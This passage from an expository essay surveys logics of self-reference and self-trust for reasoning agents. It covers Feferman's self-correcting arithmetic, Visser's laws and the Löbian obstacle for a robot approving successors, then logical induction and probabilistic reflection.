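Sentences like N and L can arise unintentionally, even though they look contrived. In an example from Bolander, a robot that moves blocks knows that it knows nothing about a striped block, which is useful to know before making a plan. Suppose the designer counts any sentence that mentions the striped block as being about it. Then "I know nothing about the striped block" is itself about the block. If the robot knows this sentence, then by the soundness schema the sentence is true, so the robot knows no sentence about the block, including this one, which is a contradiction.

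The designer could apply self-trust and the other principles only to safe sentences. According to Bolander, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that this restores consistency if B is always applied to the name of a particular sentence that is itself safe. This condition allows "I believe that the door is open" but excludes "Some of my beliefs are false", because the latter refers to beliefs in general without naming any. A fallible robot needs that excluded sentence, and the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency when the principles are applied to it.

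Bolander looks for a larger class of safe sentences by drawing a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. "Some of my beliefs are false" also seems to fail this test, if it is one of the beliefs it refers to. "Some of my beliefs about doors are false" may be safe, if it doesn't itself count as a belief about doors.

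If the robot is to speak freely about its beliefs, the designer has to give up self-trust, some of its introspection, or consistency.

### Giving up self-trust

Bolander shows that even if the robot stops claiming that its beliefs are true, it becomes inconsistent if it has perfect introspection and can form a sentence like N. With perfect introspection, the robot believes that it believes p whenever it believes p, and believes that it doesn't believe p whenever it doesn't. Moore's autoepistemic agent, which has the same self-knowledge, also becomes inconsistent once it can form such a sentence. The robot must therefore also give up some introspection. PA, if it is consistent, has only the first of these two abilities.

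Giving up all self-trust also seems excessive. In an example Perlis adapts from Moore, someone may reasonably think "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one" without believing that he has an elder brother. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent whose B meets the derivability conditions can't believe this conditional without also believing that it has an elder brother.

Perlis proves that an agent can consistently have this kind of trust for all sentences that don't mention belief, such as claims about doors. The proof takes a model of the agent's original theory and interprets BA as "A is true in this model", which makes BA → A true for every such sentence. The agent can also accept BA for every theorem A of its original theory. But necessitation doesn't extend to the new sentences about belief, so the robot can't fully report on the beliefs that express its trust.

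### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach keeps belief consistent by giving up positive introspection. His first Löb-safe logic has separate operators for knowledge and belief, both of which satisfy distribution. Its other principles are:

- Whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent believes it.
- The agent knows every theorem.
- The agent never believes a sentence and its negation.
- The agent believes A only if it does not believe that it doesn't know A.

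The last principle, Reasonable Belief, requires some modesty, but the agent need not think that all its beliefs are knowledge. A second, weaker logic replaces Reasonable Belief with the principle that the agent believes A only if it does not know that it doesn't know A. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived for belief in either logic.

A defender of the usual logics of knowledge and belief can object that these logics need no such repair, because their languages contain no sentences like L and N and so they are already consistent. Ahrenbach again answers that a human-like agent must be able to form such sentences. He adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define a fact as common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge.

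The example of common knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the definition never negates the part that refers back to the whole, and ordinary models of knowledge contain sentences that fit it. N, by contrast, refers to itself under a negation, and L does so in the "if" part of a conditional. Perlis argues more convincingly that a language able to describe substitution in general, and assert the results, can also produce sentences like N. Anyone who uses language can discuss replacing one expression with another, as in "I would have understood if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith'".

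But if Ahrenbach is right that the logic needs these sentences, his own logics fail. Montague's proof uses only the soundness schema and necessitation, and both of Ahrenbach's logics keep these principles for knowledge. If N means "the agent does not know this sentence", the same six lines produce a contradiction. Perlis had already proved in 1988 that modal logics with these principles become inconsistent once they can express substitution. Ahrenbach's models show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from his axioms, but they contain no sentence like N.

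In the first logic, belief causes a contradiction even without the principle that knowledge is true. Let N be equivalent to ¬BN again.

1. Whatever the agent knows, it believes. So if it believes ¬BN, it also believes that it doesn't know N.
2. By Reasonable Belief, if it believes N, it does not believe that it doesn't know N. By line 1, it then does not believe ¬BN either.
3. N and ¬BN are equivalent, so if it believes N, it does not believe N. Therefore it does not believe N.
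4. This proves ¬BN, and hence N. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows N and therefore believes it, which contradicts line 3.

Giving up positive introspection can avoid contradiction if the designer keeps only distribution, necessitation and the principle that beliefs never conflict, as a model with stages shows. At stage 0 the agent believes nothing, and at every later stage it believes exactly the sentences that were true one stage earlier. N is true at stage 0, because the agent doesn't believe it. At stage 1 the agent believes N, so N is false, and at stage 2 N is true again. All the principles hold at every stage, except that a theorem whose proof uses necessitation may become true only after a few stages. No contradiction is ever true, so none is a theorem.

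Positive introspection fails in this model because the agent's beliefs about itself are always one stage out of date. At stage 1 it believes N but doesn't yet believe that it believes N. The model isn't a practical design, since the agent believes every truth of arithmetic from stage 1 on, but a real program can use the same delay.

### Reasoning through a contradiction

Perlis and his colleagues later developed active logic, in which reasoning takes time and the agent can reason about the time it takes. Goldberg and Perlis describe a recent version in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications* (2022). The agent has a finite list of beliefs at each step and draws only the next round of conclusions. If it believes A, A → B and B → C at step 1, it adds B at step 2 and C at step 3. It also has a belief about which step it has reached, and replaces that belief at every step.

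Most beliefs carry over from one step to the next. But if the agent finds both P and ¬P in its list of beliefs, it carries over neither and records that the two conflicted at that step. This keeps a contradiction from filling the list with arbitrary conclusions. To check whether it believes a sentence, the agent looks for it in the current list and records the result at the next step, so it doesn't need an oracle to tell it what it doesn't believe.

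In one example, the program starts with the rules that molluscs have shells, cephalopods are molluscs, and cephalopods have no shells. It then observes that Steve is a cephalopod. One step later it concludes that Steve is a mollusc and has no shell, and at the next step, that he has a shell. Because the two conclusions about his shell contradict each other, the program stops relying on either.

It then applies a general axiom that turns a rule about a broader category into a default when a narrower category supplies a counterexample. "Molluscs have shells" becomes "molluscs typically have shells". Other axioms restore the conclusion that came from the narrower category, so the program believes that Steve has no shell and is an abnormal mollusc.

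Goldberg and Perlis also had the program ask itself at each step whether it believed that Steve has a shell:

| Step asked about | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | The belief conflicts with its negation, so the program distrusts it |
| 5 | Both yes and no | The program has derived both conclusions again |
| 8 | No | The program has restored the belief that Steve has no shell |

At step 6 the program detects the second conflict and also distrusts the two answers it gave about step 5. Goldberg and Perlis defend such changes of mind by arguing that no reasoner can use a fact before learning it.

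The program withdraws a conclusion and also finds the rule that was too strong and weakens it. But it can do this only because the designer wrote axioms for conflicts between broader and narrower categories. In the corridor, the rule about working hours and the rule about the sensor don't concern such categories, so the designer would have to add another axiom for the program to choose between them.

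The robot with 96 predictions could hold all of them in active logic, along with the belief that they are not all true. The conflict would appear only if it derived their conjunction. It would then drop the conjunction and its negation but keep the separate predictions, much as the zookeeper does. Without a further axiom, it might derive the same conflict again a few steps later. The logic detects a conflict only when a sentence and its negation are both on the list, so until then the robot may act on beliefs that cannot all be true.

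## Arithmetic that corrects itself

The program that reasons about Steve's shell stops relying on a conclusion once it has also derived the opposite. *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (Feferman 1960) gave arithmetic a similar safeguard much earlier. Feferman's version of PA has the same axioms and the same proofs, but a proof counts only if PA's axioms, ordered by Gödel number, are consistent up to the last one the proof uses. *Peano's Smart Children* (Visser 1989) studies this system and several relatives. PA proves that each of them is consistent, although it can't prove its own consistency.

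Feferman recalls in *My route to arithmetization* that he devised the construction to show that PA plus the statement "PA is inconsistent" can be translated into PA so that theorems remain theorems. At a conference lunch in 1996, Per Lindström told him that this result has a two-line proof. The construction is still useful because it shows exactly what a self-correcting layer over PA can establish about itself.

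### Crossing out proofs

Visser describes the system as a program that generates PA's proofs one after another and accepts their conclusions. If the program finds a proof of a contradiction, it looks up the largest axiom in that proof. It crosses out every proof that uses that axiom or a larger one, and skips such proofs from then on. Each further contradiction lowers the limit on which axioms it can use. A proof that the program generates and never crosses out is stable. △A means that the system accepts A, which for Feferman's system means that A has a stable proof.

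PA presumably contains no contradiction, so suppose the robot runs the same process on five axioms about its building:

1. If the door is open, the trip takes four minutes.
2. The door is open.
3. The lift works.
4. The trip does not take four minutes.
5. The battery is full.

The program accepts all five axioms and concludes that the trip takes four minutes. It then finds that axioms 1, 2 and 4 contradict each other. Axiom 4 is the highest-numbered of these, so the program crosses out every proof that uses axiom 4 or 5. The robot still believes that the trip takes four minutes and that the lift works, but it no longer believes that the battery is full, although the battery had nothing to do with the conflict. Magari's dialectical systems would have dropped only axiom 4.

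If the proof of the first contradiction had used axiom 5 unnecessarily, the program would at first have dropped only axiom 5. It would have dropped axiom 4 after finding a second contradiction whose proof didn't use axiom 5.

Henk (2016) points out in *Nonstandard Provability for Peano Arithmetic* that an observer would have to wait forever to be sure that a proof is stable. But for any particular finite part of its axioms, PA proves that this part is consistent. Given a finished PA proof, PA can therefore prove that the program will never cross it out. Visser notes the odd result that someone who knows only what PA proves can know of each proof that it is stable without knowing that all of them are. The general claim would amount to the consistency of PA.

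### Filters that never take anything back

Rosser's system uses a simpler test. It accepts the conclusion of a PA proof if there is no shorter PA proof of the conclusion's negation. PA has a short proof that ⊥ is false, and a finite check shows that no proof of ⊥ is shorter. So PA proves that Rosser's system does not accept ⊥.

This protection is weak. If PA were inconsistent, the shortest proof of A could be shorter than the shortest proof of ¬A, which could in turn be shorter than the shortest proof of ¬¬A. Rosser's system would then accept both A and ¬A, because each has a shorter proof than its negation. Georg Kreisel's variant rules out accepting both.

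Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna defined a system that goes through PA's proofs in order and accepts a conclusion only if it is consistent, by propositional logic, with everything accepted so far. Visser's slightly modified version rejects a conclusion if, together with the sentences already accepted, it would imply ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. This also excludes contradictions, since a contradiction implies every sentence, including ¬□⊥.

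These systems reject some conclusions but never withdraw one that they have accepted, so a program can list everything they accept. Feferman's program does withdraw conclusions, so the theorems it has listed so far may include some that it will later cross out.

### Seven laws

Visser shows that PA proves the following laws for the modified Bernardi–Montagna system (the first is a rule about what PA proves):

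| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ △A | If PA proves A, it also proves that the system accepts A |
| △(A → B) → (△A → △B) | The system accepts what follows from accepted sentences in one step |
| ¬△⊥ | The system never accepts a contradiction |
| □A → △□A | If PA proves A, the system accepts that PA proves A |
| △A → □△A | If the system accepts A, PA proves that it does |
| ¬□⊥ → (△A ↔ □A) | If PA is consistent, the system accepts exactly what PA proves |
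| □⊥ → (△A or △¬A) | If PA is inconsistent, the system takes a side on every sentence |

It follows that △A → □A, meaning that PA proves whatever the system accepts. This is part of the sixth law if PA is consistent, and it holds trivially if PA is inconsistent, because PA then proves everything.

The sixth law follows from Gödel's second theorem. If PA is consistent, its theorems never imply ¬□⊥, so the filter rejects nothing. For the seventh law, suppose PA is inconsistent, so that it proves both A and ¬A. If adding A and adding ¬A to the accepted sentences would each imply ¬□⊥, then the accepted sentences would already imply it, which the filter prevents. So the system accepts at least one of A and ¬A.

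Visser modified the system so that the fourth law would hold. If PA were inconsistent, the original system might reach a proof of "PA is consistent" first and accept that statement. It would then have to reject the true statement that PA proves a contradiction.

Feferman's system satisfies the first six laws. The first holds because a PA proof of A uses axioms only up to some limit, and PA proves that the axioms up to that limit are consistent. The second holds because the system can combine two accepted proofs by taking the larger of their limits. The fourth holds because checking that a list of lines is a proof requires only a few basic axioms, which PA proves consistent. More generally, PA proves that whenever a program halts, Feferman's system accepts that it halts.

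The list of laws for Feferman's system omits the seventh. If PA were inconsistent, the system would keep only a finite, consistent set of axioms, and by Gödel's first theorem these would leave some sentence undecided. Visser describes a modified Feferman system for which all seven laws hold.

### A stronger form of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can itself be proved in PA, as the principle □(□A → A) → □A. The laws for △ yield a stronger version, △(□A → A) → △A. Suppose the system accepts □A → A:

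1. Then □(□A → A), because PA proves whatever the system accepts.
2. So □A, by Löb's theorem inside PA.
3. So △□A, by the fourth law.
4. So △A, by the second law, from line 3 and the supposition.

This proof doesn't use the seventh law, so the principle also holds for Feferman's system. To recover the original version, suppose □(□A → A). If PA is consistent, △ and □ agree, and the stronger version gives □A. If PA is inconsistent, □A holds anyway.

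When A is ⊥, the principle states that if the system accepted ¬□⊥ ("PA is consistent"), it would accept ⊥. It never accepts ⊥, so PA proves that the system never accepts ¬□⊥. In general, a layer can assume the core's consistency without proof, but these layers can't, because they only select from what the core proves.

The principle fails if △ replaces □ inside the brackets. The system accepts ¬△⊥, or equivalently △⊥ → ⊥, but it doesn't accept ⊥. Here ¬△⊥ means that the system doesn't accept a contradiction. PA can't prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs.

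Ordinary provability and △ also differ on Henkin's 1952 question, which asks whether every sentence equivalent to its own provability is a theorem. For ordinary provability, the answer is yes. For △ it is no, because PA refutes both ⊥ and △⊥, which makes them equivalent, and ⊥ is not a theorem. Visser found infinitely many sentences of this kind for Feferman's system, no two of them provably equivalent.

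The robot that only builds copies of itself may therefore lose its false proof that it sees to the button, if "sees to" depends on what Feferman's system accepts rather than on what T proves. It still never presses the button. Visser left open whether sentences of this kind that come directly from self-reference are true.

### Why Gödel's theorem survives

For Feferman's system, the proof of ¬△⊥ takes one line. An accepted proof must use consistent axioms, and consistent axioms cannot prove a contradiction.

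Gödel's second theorem is about □, and PA still doesn't prove ¬□⊥. If PA is consistent, the system has exactly PA's theorems, but PA can't prove that the two sets are the same. If PA proved △⊥ ↔ □⊥, then ¬□⊥ would follow from ¬△⊥, which PA does prove. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) concludes that the theorem needs a more careful statement, because two formulas can pick out the same theorems while PA proves the consistency statement for only one of them.

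The filters gain provable consistency by giving up provable closure under predicate logic. They test for contradictions using propositional logic, which treats "every door is locked" and "door 3 is unlocked" as unrelated sentences, so if PA were inconsistent, the modified Bernardi–Montagna system might accept both. If PA is consistent, the accepted sentences are closed under predicate logic, but PA can't prove this. By a result of Feferman's, no system of this listable kind can both prove its own consistency and be provably closed under predicate logic.

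Visser shows that if a designer restores the missing logic by treating the accepted sentences as axioms and drawing every consequence, PA proves that the resulting theory has exactly PA's theorems. The guarantee of consistency is then lost.

Feferman's system keeps predicate logic but gives up listability. A single proof of a contradiction would refute the ordinary claim that PA is consistent, but not the corresponding claim about Feferman's system, because the system would cross that proof out. *Second incompleteness theorem*, a survey, notes that the consistency statement for Feferman's system has a more complicated logical form than Gödel's, with a "for every" followed by a "there is".

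### What the system can't know about its own beliefs

The laws include △A → □△A but cannot include positive introspection, △A → △△A. The first two laws are necessitation and distribution for △, so if PA also proved positive introspection, Löb's theorem would yield a proof of ⊥ from △⊥ → ⊥.

The failure shows up in the sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬△G. Suppose the system accepts G:

1. PA proves G → ¬△G, so the system also accepts ¬△G, by the first two laws.
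2. It never accepts a contradiction, so it doesn't accept △G.

The system would then accept G while also falsely accepting that it doesn't accept G. This could happen only if PA were inconsistent, but PA can't rule it out. If PA proved ¬△G, it would prove G, and then △G by the first law, contradicting ¬△G.

If PA is consistent, positive introspection is true of the system. PA proves every sentence the system accepts, so PA also proves that the system accepts it, and the system accepts that theorem too. The system lacks only a proof that its introspection works.

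This also explains why the modified Bernardi–Montagna system, unlike Feferman's, does not provably accept every true statement that some program halts. A program can list what the modified system accepts, so △A is equivalent to a statement that a certain program halts. If the system provably accepted every true statement of this kind, it would provably accept △A whenever △A was true. That is positive introspection, and it would make PA inconsistent. The argument doesn't apply to Feferman's system, where △A is not that kind of statement because a proof has to survive forever.

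### Later work

Shavrukov (1992), in *A Smart Child of Peano's*, which came out in a journal in 1994, completed the description of Feferman's system. He used a version that cuts back the complexity of the formulas allowed in induction instead of a list of axioms. His logic LF yields every principle in the language of □, △ and the ordinary connectives that PA can prove about the two notions, as GL does for □ alone. Besides familiar laws, it contains this one:

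△A → △((△B → B) or △A)

If the system accepts A, it accepts that either it is right about B or it accepts A. Roughly, the axioms that prove A are strong enough to show that a smaller part of the theory is right about B. Either the system still has those axioms and so accepts A, or it has cut back to such a smaller part and so is right about B. This law partly replaces positive introspection and self-trust. A 1995 review of *A smart child of Peano's* also gives the principles that are true but not necessarily provable in PA, including △A → A and △A → △△A for every A.

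Self-correction doesn't always avoid Löb's theorem. Henk and Shavrukov (2016) studied a predicate that resembles Feferman's but tests whether each stage of the theory is consistent with all true universal sentences, which is a stronger condition than ordinary consistency. The predicate keeps every stage whose predecessors all pass the test, so it can include the first stage that fails. Its logic is GL, the same as for ordinary provability, so PA can't prove that the predicate is consistent. According to Henk, a slight change to the definition produces a predicate that obeys the same laws as Feferman's. Whether a self-correcting system can prove its own consistency therefore depends on details of the test.

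Logicians are still studying how much depends on such details. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) is part of a project on how the exact form of Gödel's second theorem varies with the derivability conditions and the wording of the consistency statement. *On provability logics of Niebergall arithmetic* (2024) studies another theory that proves a natural formalisation of its own consistency.

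### What an agent would gain

If PA is consistent, a robot that replaces □ with △ neither gains nor loses theorems. The safeguard helps only if PA is inconsistent, which is very unlikely. In that case, an ordinary agent could prove anything, while Feferman's system would fall back on a consistent part of PA. The modified Bernardi–Montagna system would be less helpful, because it would decide every sentence according to which proofs happened to come first.

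The robot also can't prove the whole soundness schema, △A → A. By Montague's theorem, the schema and the first law together would make PA inconsistent. For Feferman's system, however, PA does prove △A → A whenever A is a universal sentence, as Visser notes in passing for the modified version:

1. Suppose the system accepts A but A is false.
2. A has a counterexample, which a program can find and check. So the system also accepts ¬A.
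3. It then accepts a contradiction, which it never does.

This looks like what the old robot needed to approve a new route planner, because a universal sentence can express safety at every time t, as in Fallenstein's sequence of theories. Suppose the new robot performs an action only if Feferman's system accepts that the action is safe in this sense. The old robot can then prove in PA that every action the new one performs is safe, without running into the Löbian obstacle.

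The new robot can't follow this rule. To know that the system accepts a proof, it has to know that the axioms up to the largest one in the proof are consistent, and it can't establish that by watching for any finite time. It could prove their consistency in PA, but the old robot would have to trust that proof in advance. If the new robot acts on proofs it hasn't crossed out yet, the old one can't rule out that it will act on a proof it later withdraws. PA does prove the soundness schema for any fixed finite part of its axioms, so the old robot could approve a successor limited to that part, but this is the weaker successor again.

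A filter would let the new robot confirm acceptance in finite time, but the old robot would lose its proof of safety. For a listable system, G is a universal sentence, because it states that G never appears on the list, and PA can't prove △G → G, by the argument behind Montague's theorem.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) argues that PA can verify its own consistency without a special notion of proof, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. Artemov treats consistency as an infinite list of claims. The claim for each number n is that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He constructs a computable function that turns each n into a PA proof of its claim, and PA proves that the function always works. He accepts that PA can't prove the single sentence that covers every n.

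With Artemov's function, the robot can certify each finished proof individually, as it already could. To infer "every claim on the list is true" from "PA proves every claim on the list", it still needs an instance of the soundness schema that PA can't prove.

Artemov also describes a trick function that meets the same formal requirements. If n codes a proof of 0 = 1, the function uses that contradiction to prove that n doesn't code one. Otherwise, it just records the result of checking n. He excludes such functions by requiring a sound informal argument behind the formal one, and points out that logicians make a similar informal judgement when they prefer Gödel's consistency sentence to Rosser's. This seems a fair reply to other logicians, but a robot that only checks formal proofs cannot make that judgement.

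None of these systems was designed for observations, and Feferman's handles them badly. Suppose the designer adds "the door is open at ten" to PA as axiom 40 and then, after an observation, adds "the door is closed at ten" as axiom 60. When the system finds the contradiction, it drops axiom 60 and everything after it. It therefore keeps the old belief about the door, regardless of which belief is more probable, and loses all but finitely many of PA's induction axioms. Moving the door sentences further down the list doesn't solve this, because infinitely many axioms follow every place on the list.

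## A reasoner whose confidence in unproved claims rises and falls

When two sentences about the door conflict, Feferman's system keeps the one that comes earlier in its list, even if the other is more probable. A reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence can do better. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a reasoner. Its fixed deductive core produces a list of theorems that only grows, and a non-monotonic layer above the core gives every sentence a probability that may rise or fall each day.

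Ordinary probability theory can't supply these probabilities, because it requires a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then arithmetic can prove it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

A robot can easily face this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the building's software computes a digit of π each morning, choosing a far later digit than the day before, and keeps the corridor door shut if the digit is a 7. The robot knows the program, so it could work out whether the door will be shut without looking. But the software runs on a much faster computer, and the robot would need a year to do the calculation.

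### Prices and traders

Let Dₙ be the finite set of sentences on the list on day n. Each day's set includes the previous day's. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem that PA proves in at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner also gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1, which Garrabrant and colleagues treat as a market price. A share in a sentence A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%.

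Traders are imaginary programs that test the prices. Each day, a trader receives all the prices so far and places orders to buy or sell shares, which the reasoner must accept. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50, and from then on every share is worth $1. By day 110 the trader has gained $55, and its gains keep growing.

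A trader can also profit from sentences that are never added to the list. PA may prove "A or B" without proving either one. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 together, whichever sentence is true.

Each way of assigning "true" or "false" to sentences gives a value to the trader's cash and shares on day n. The definition of exploitation uses only the assignments that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make everything in Dₙ true. The trader exploits the market if the values under these assignments, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant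 and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any list that a program can generate.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

The prices have to keep traders from making money, but the traders' orders depend on the prices, so there may be no prices that work. Suppose a trader buys the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise. The sentence is true whenever the trader buys it and false whenever the trader sells it, so the trader makes money at any price.

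Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring that orders change continuously with prices. If a continuous trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, it does neither at some price in between. The same holds for the combined order of a group of traders. Suppose that at a price of p dollars one trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and another orders 20 × (0.3 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At 40 cents, the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so their orders cancel.

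The algorithm goes through a list of efficient traders. Each day it combines more of them into a single "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading. One trader could still grow rich at the expense of the others, so the algorithm also caps what each trader can lose, and the caps add up to a finite amount. No trader on the list can then gain without limit.

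### A digit of π, from estimate to proof

Consider the sentence "the digit for day 1,000 is a 7". The price might change as the reasoner learns more:

| What the list shows about the digit | Price of "it is a 7" |
|---|---|
| Only which digit it is | About 10 cents |
| It is odd | About 20 cents |
| It is odd and not a 3 | About 25 cents |
| It is a 9 | Falls towards 0 |

The first price comes from a theorem about sequences of sentences that look random. Suppose one in ten of the daily sentences is true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out days when 7s are more or less common. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price kept dropping well below 10 cents, a trader could buy on those days and profit on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, so *Logical Induction* states this as an assumption.

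The middle rows are an idealised illustration. Each day has ten sentences, one for each possible digit, and PA proves that exactly one is true. The criterion guarantees that on late enough days their prices add up to nearly $1, even while the reasoner can't tell which sentence is true. When a partial result rules out some digits, the prices of the others have to rise.

In the last row, the reasoner gives up a suspicion that had been growing stronger, even though it has only added theorems to its list. The robot couldn't wait for this result on the day, but at ten o'clock it could already use the estimate of a 90% chance that the door was open.

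### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. As with Putnam's trial-and-error procedures, an observer can't tell in general when the price has finished moving.

The price of a sentence converges to $1 if the theory proves it, to $0 if the theory refutes it, and to a value strictly in between if the theory does neither. To see why the limit can't be $0 in the last case, suppose a trader starts with $1 and spends at most 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, at most 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, so that it never risks more than its dollar. If the price fell towards $0, the trader would collect an endless number of shares, and since the theory never refutes the sentence, some permitted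 assignment would always value each share at $1.

Perhaps the most useful guarantee concerns sequences of provable sentences. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then the price of Aₙ on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program chooses which of three lifts to run each day. It always outputs 1, 2 or 3, but the theory can't prove this in general. Running the program to the end proves each day's case, but may take years. After enough days, the reasoner becomes nearly certain of the day's case without waiting for the run to finish. Otherwise, a trader could keep making money by buying a share whenever the price was below 95 cents and waiting for the proof.

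The same kind of learning applies to consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the reasoner becomes nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, provided PA is consistent. A reasoner whose list contains only PA's theorems can also come to trust ZFC up to any such length. A logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, so it does more than assume that theories are consistent until it finds a contradiction. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the reasoner's confidence on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0, even if the contradictions take far longer to find.

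The price of the general sentence "PA is consistent" never approaches $1, however many instances are checked successfully, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. Haim Gaifman asked for a less cautious reasoner, one that approaches certainty about a universal claim as it sees all the instances come out true. Garrabrant and colleagues report a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can approach beliefs that meet this demand while also staying undogmatic about undecided sentences and satisfying even a weak form of coherence.

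### Probabilities that describe themselves

The forerunner of this design was Paul Christiano's probabilistic reflection of 2013. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced it, describes a probability function P that can appear in the sentences to which it assigns probabilities. For every sentence A and all numbers a and b:

- If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.
- If P("a ≤ P(A) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b.

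Christiano's reasoner is thus certain of true bounds on its own probabilities and assigns false ones probability zero. It need not know the exact values, so it can handle a sentence like "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%". That sentence would be true if the reasoner assigned it 29% and false if it assigned it 30%. The reasoner assigns it 30% but isn't sure of that exact figure. It thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is very slightly below 30%.

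A fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists but gives no way to compute it. The announcement does not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. A commenter found that the two principles also permit a version of the five-and-ten problem. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%". An agent can take A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or B, which pays 5. Since the agent gives G a probability of 10%, A should be worth 9. But the principles allow the agent to be sure that it will take B and to believe that G would probably be true if it took A. A then seems worth less than 5, so the agent takes B.

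A logical inductor is computable and achieves similar self-knowledge in the limit. If its price for Aₙ on day n lies clearly between two bounds that it can compute quickly, it becomes nearly certain that the price lies between them. Its prices for the self-referential sentences "my price on day n is below 30 cents" approach 30 cents, and end up so close that no efficient trader can predict whether the next one will be above or below 30 cents.

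### Self-trust without the soundness schema

A reasoner should also have some trust in its later beliefs. One requirement is that its current probability for a sentence equals its expected later probability. Logical inductors approach this, but it isn't enough for trust. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the lift works and is sure that after checking it will believe the opposite of the truth. Its expected later probability is still 50%, so it meets the requirement even though it expects its later belief to be wrong.

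Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, start from a stronger requirement. If we told the reasoner that its later probability for A will be above p, its present probability for A should become at least p:

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≥ p.

This requirement is too strong. Let A be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 80%". If we tell the reasoner that its later probability for A will be above 80%, it can infer that A is false, so its present probability for A should then be 0, not at least 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by replacing the sharp test of whether the later probability is above p with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability goes from p to p + δ, for some small δ. With this change, every logical inductor satisfies the requirement in the limit,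 for any sequence of sentences that a program can write down quickly.

Probabilistic self-trust covers everything the reasoner will come to believe, including its unproved guesses, whereas the soundness schema, □A → A, concerns proofs. Löb's theorem applies to the schema because the theory would have to prove the schema's sentences. Probabilistic self-trust adds no theorem to the list, so Löb's argument does not apply, and the theory on the list still cannot prove its own consistency.

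The case where A is a contradiction shows what the reasoner gains. For PA, the schema would then state that PA is consistent. Under the probabilistic version:

1. The reasoner's probability that a contradiction is true, and that it will later believe one with probability above p, approaches 0, because contradictions are false.
2. By self-trust, that probability is at least about p times the probability that it will later believe a contradiction with probability above p.
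3. So for any fixed p above 0, the second probability also approaches 0.

(The blurred test changes the details slightly.) The reasoner becomes nearly certain that it will not put much confidence in a contradiction, but it never proves this.

Trust of this kind would be useful to the robot considering a new route planner. If the planner were 95% confident that a route was safe, the robot could be about 95% confident too. But the theorem is about a reasoner's own later beliefs. A new planner that reasons differently is a separate program, so the robot would still need a reason to trust the planner's confidence in the same way.

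### Slow learning and no rule for action

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm that provides these guarantees as theoretically interesting but impractical, since it uses computing time inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to approach the right prices. A designer could admit only traders that run within a stricter time limit, which would make the inductor faster but less able to spot patterns.

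The guarantees also don't constrain the prices on any particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still satisfy the criterion. This is a serious weakness for a robot whose one important delivery falls on day 23.

The algorithm also doesn't determine when the reasoner has thought enough. At a 10% price for "the digit is a 7", the corridor is worth 0.9 and still beats the detour at 0.8. Another hour of calculation might change the estimate, but it would also delay the delivery. The robot can't tell from the prices whether the hour is worth spending, or which sentence to spend it on. It is also unclear whether the prices are sensible for questions about actions the agent has already proved it won't take.

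### What to record as certain

A robot with sensors needs to add observations to what it knows about arithmetic. Suppose it sees the door open at 9:55 and adds "the door is open at ten" to its list of accepted sentences. Its confidence in that sentence then approaches 100%. Even when the sensor reads "closed" at ten, its confidence can't settle at any other value, because the robot never removes sentences from the list.

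If the robot also adds "the door is closed at ten", any prices satisfy the criterion. No assignment makes both sentences true, so from that day on there is no way to value a trader's holdings. The values from earlier days have an upper limit, so no trader counts as exploiting the market. This resembles the principle of explosion, except that the robot can have any probabilities instead of believing every sentence.

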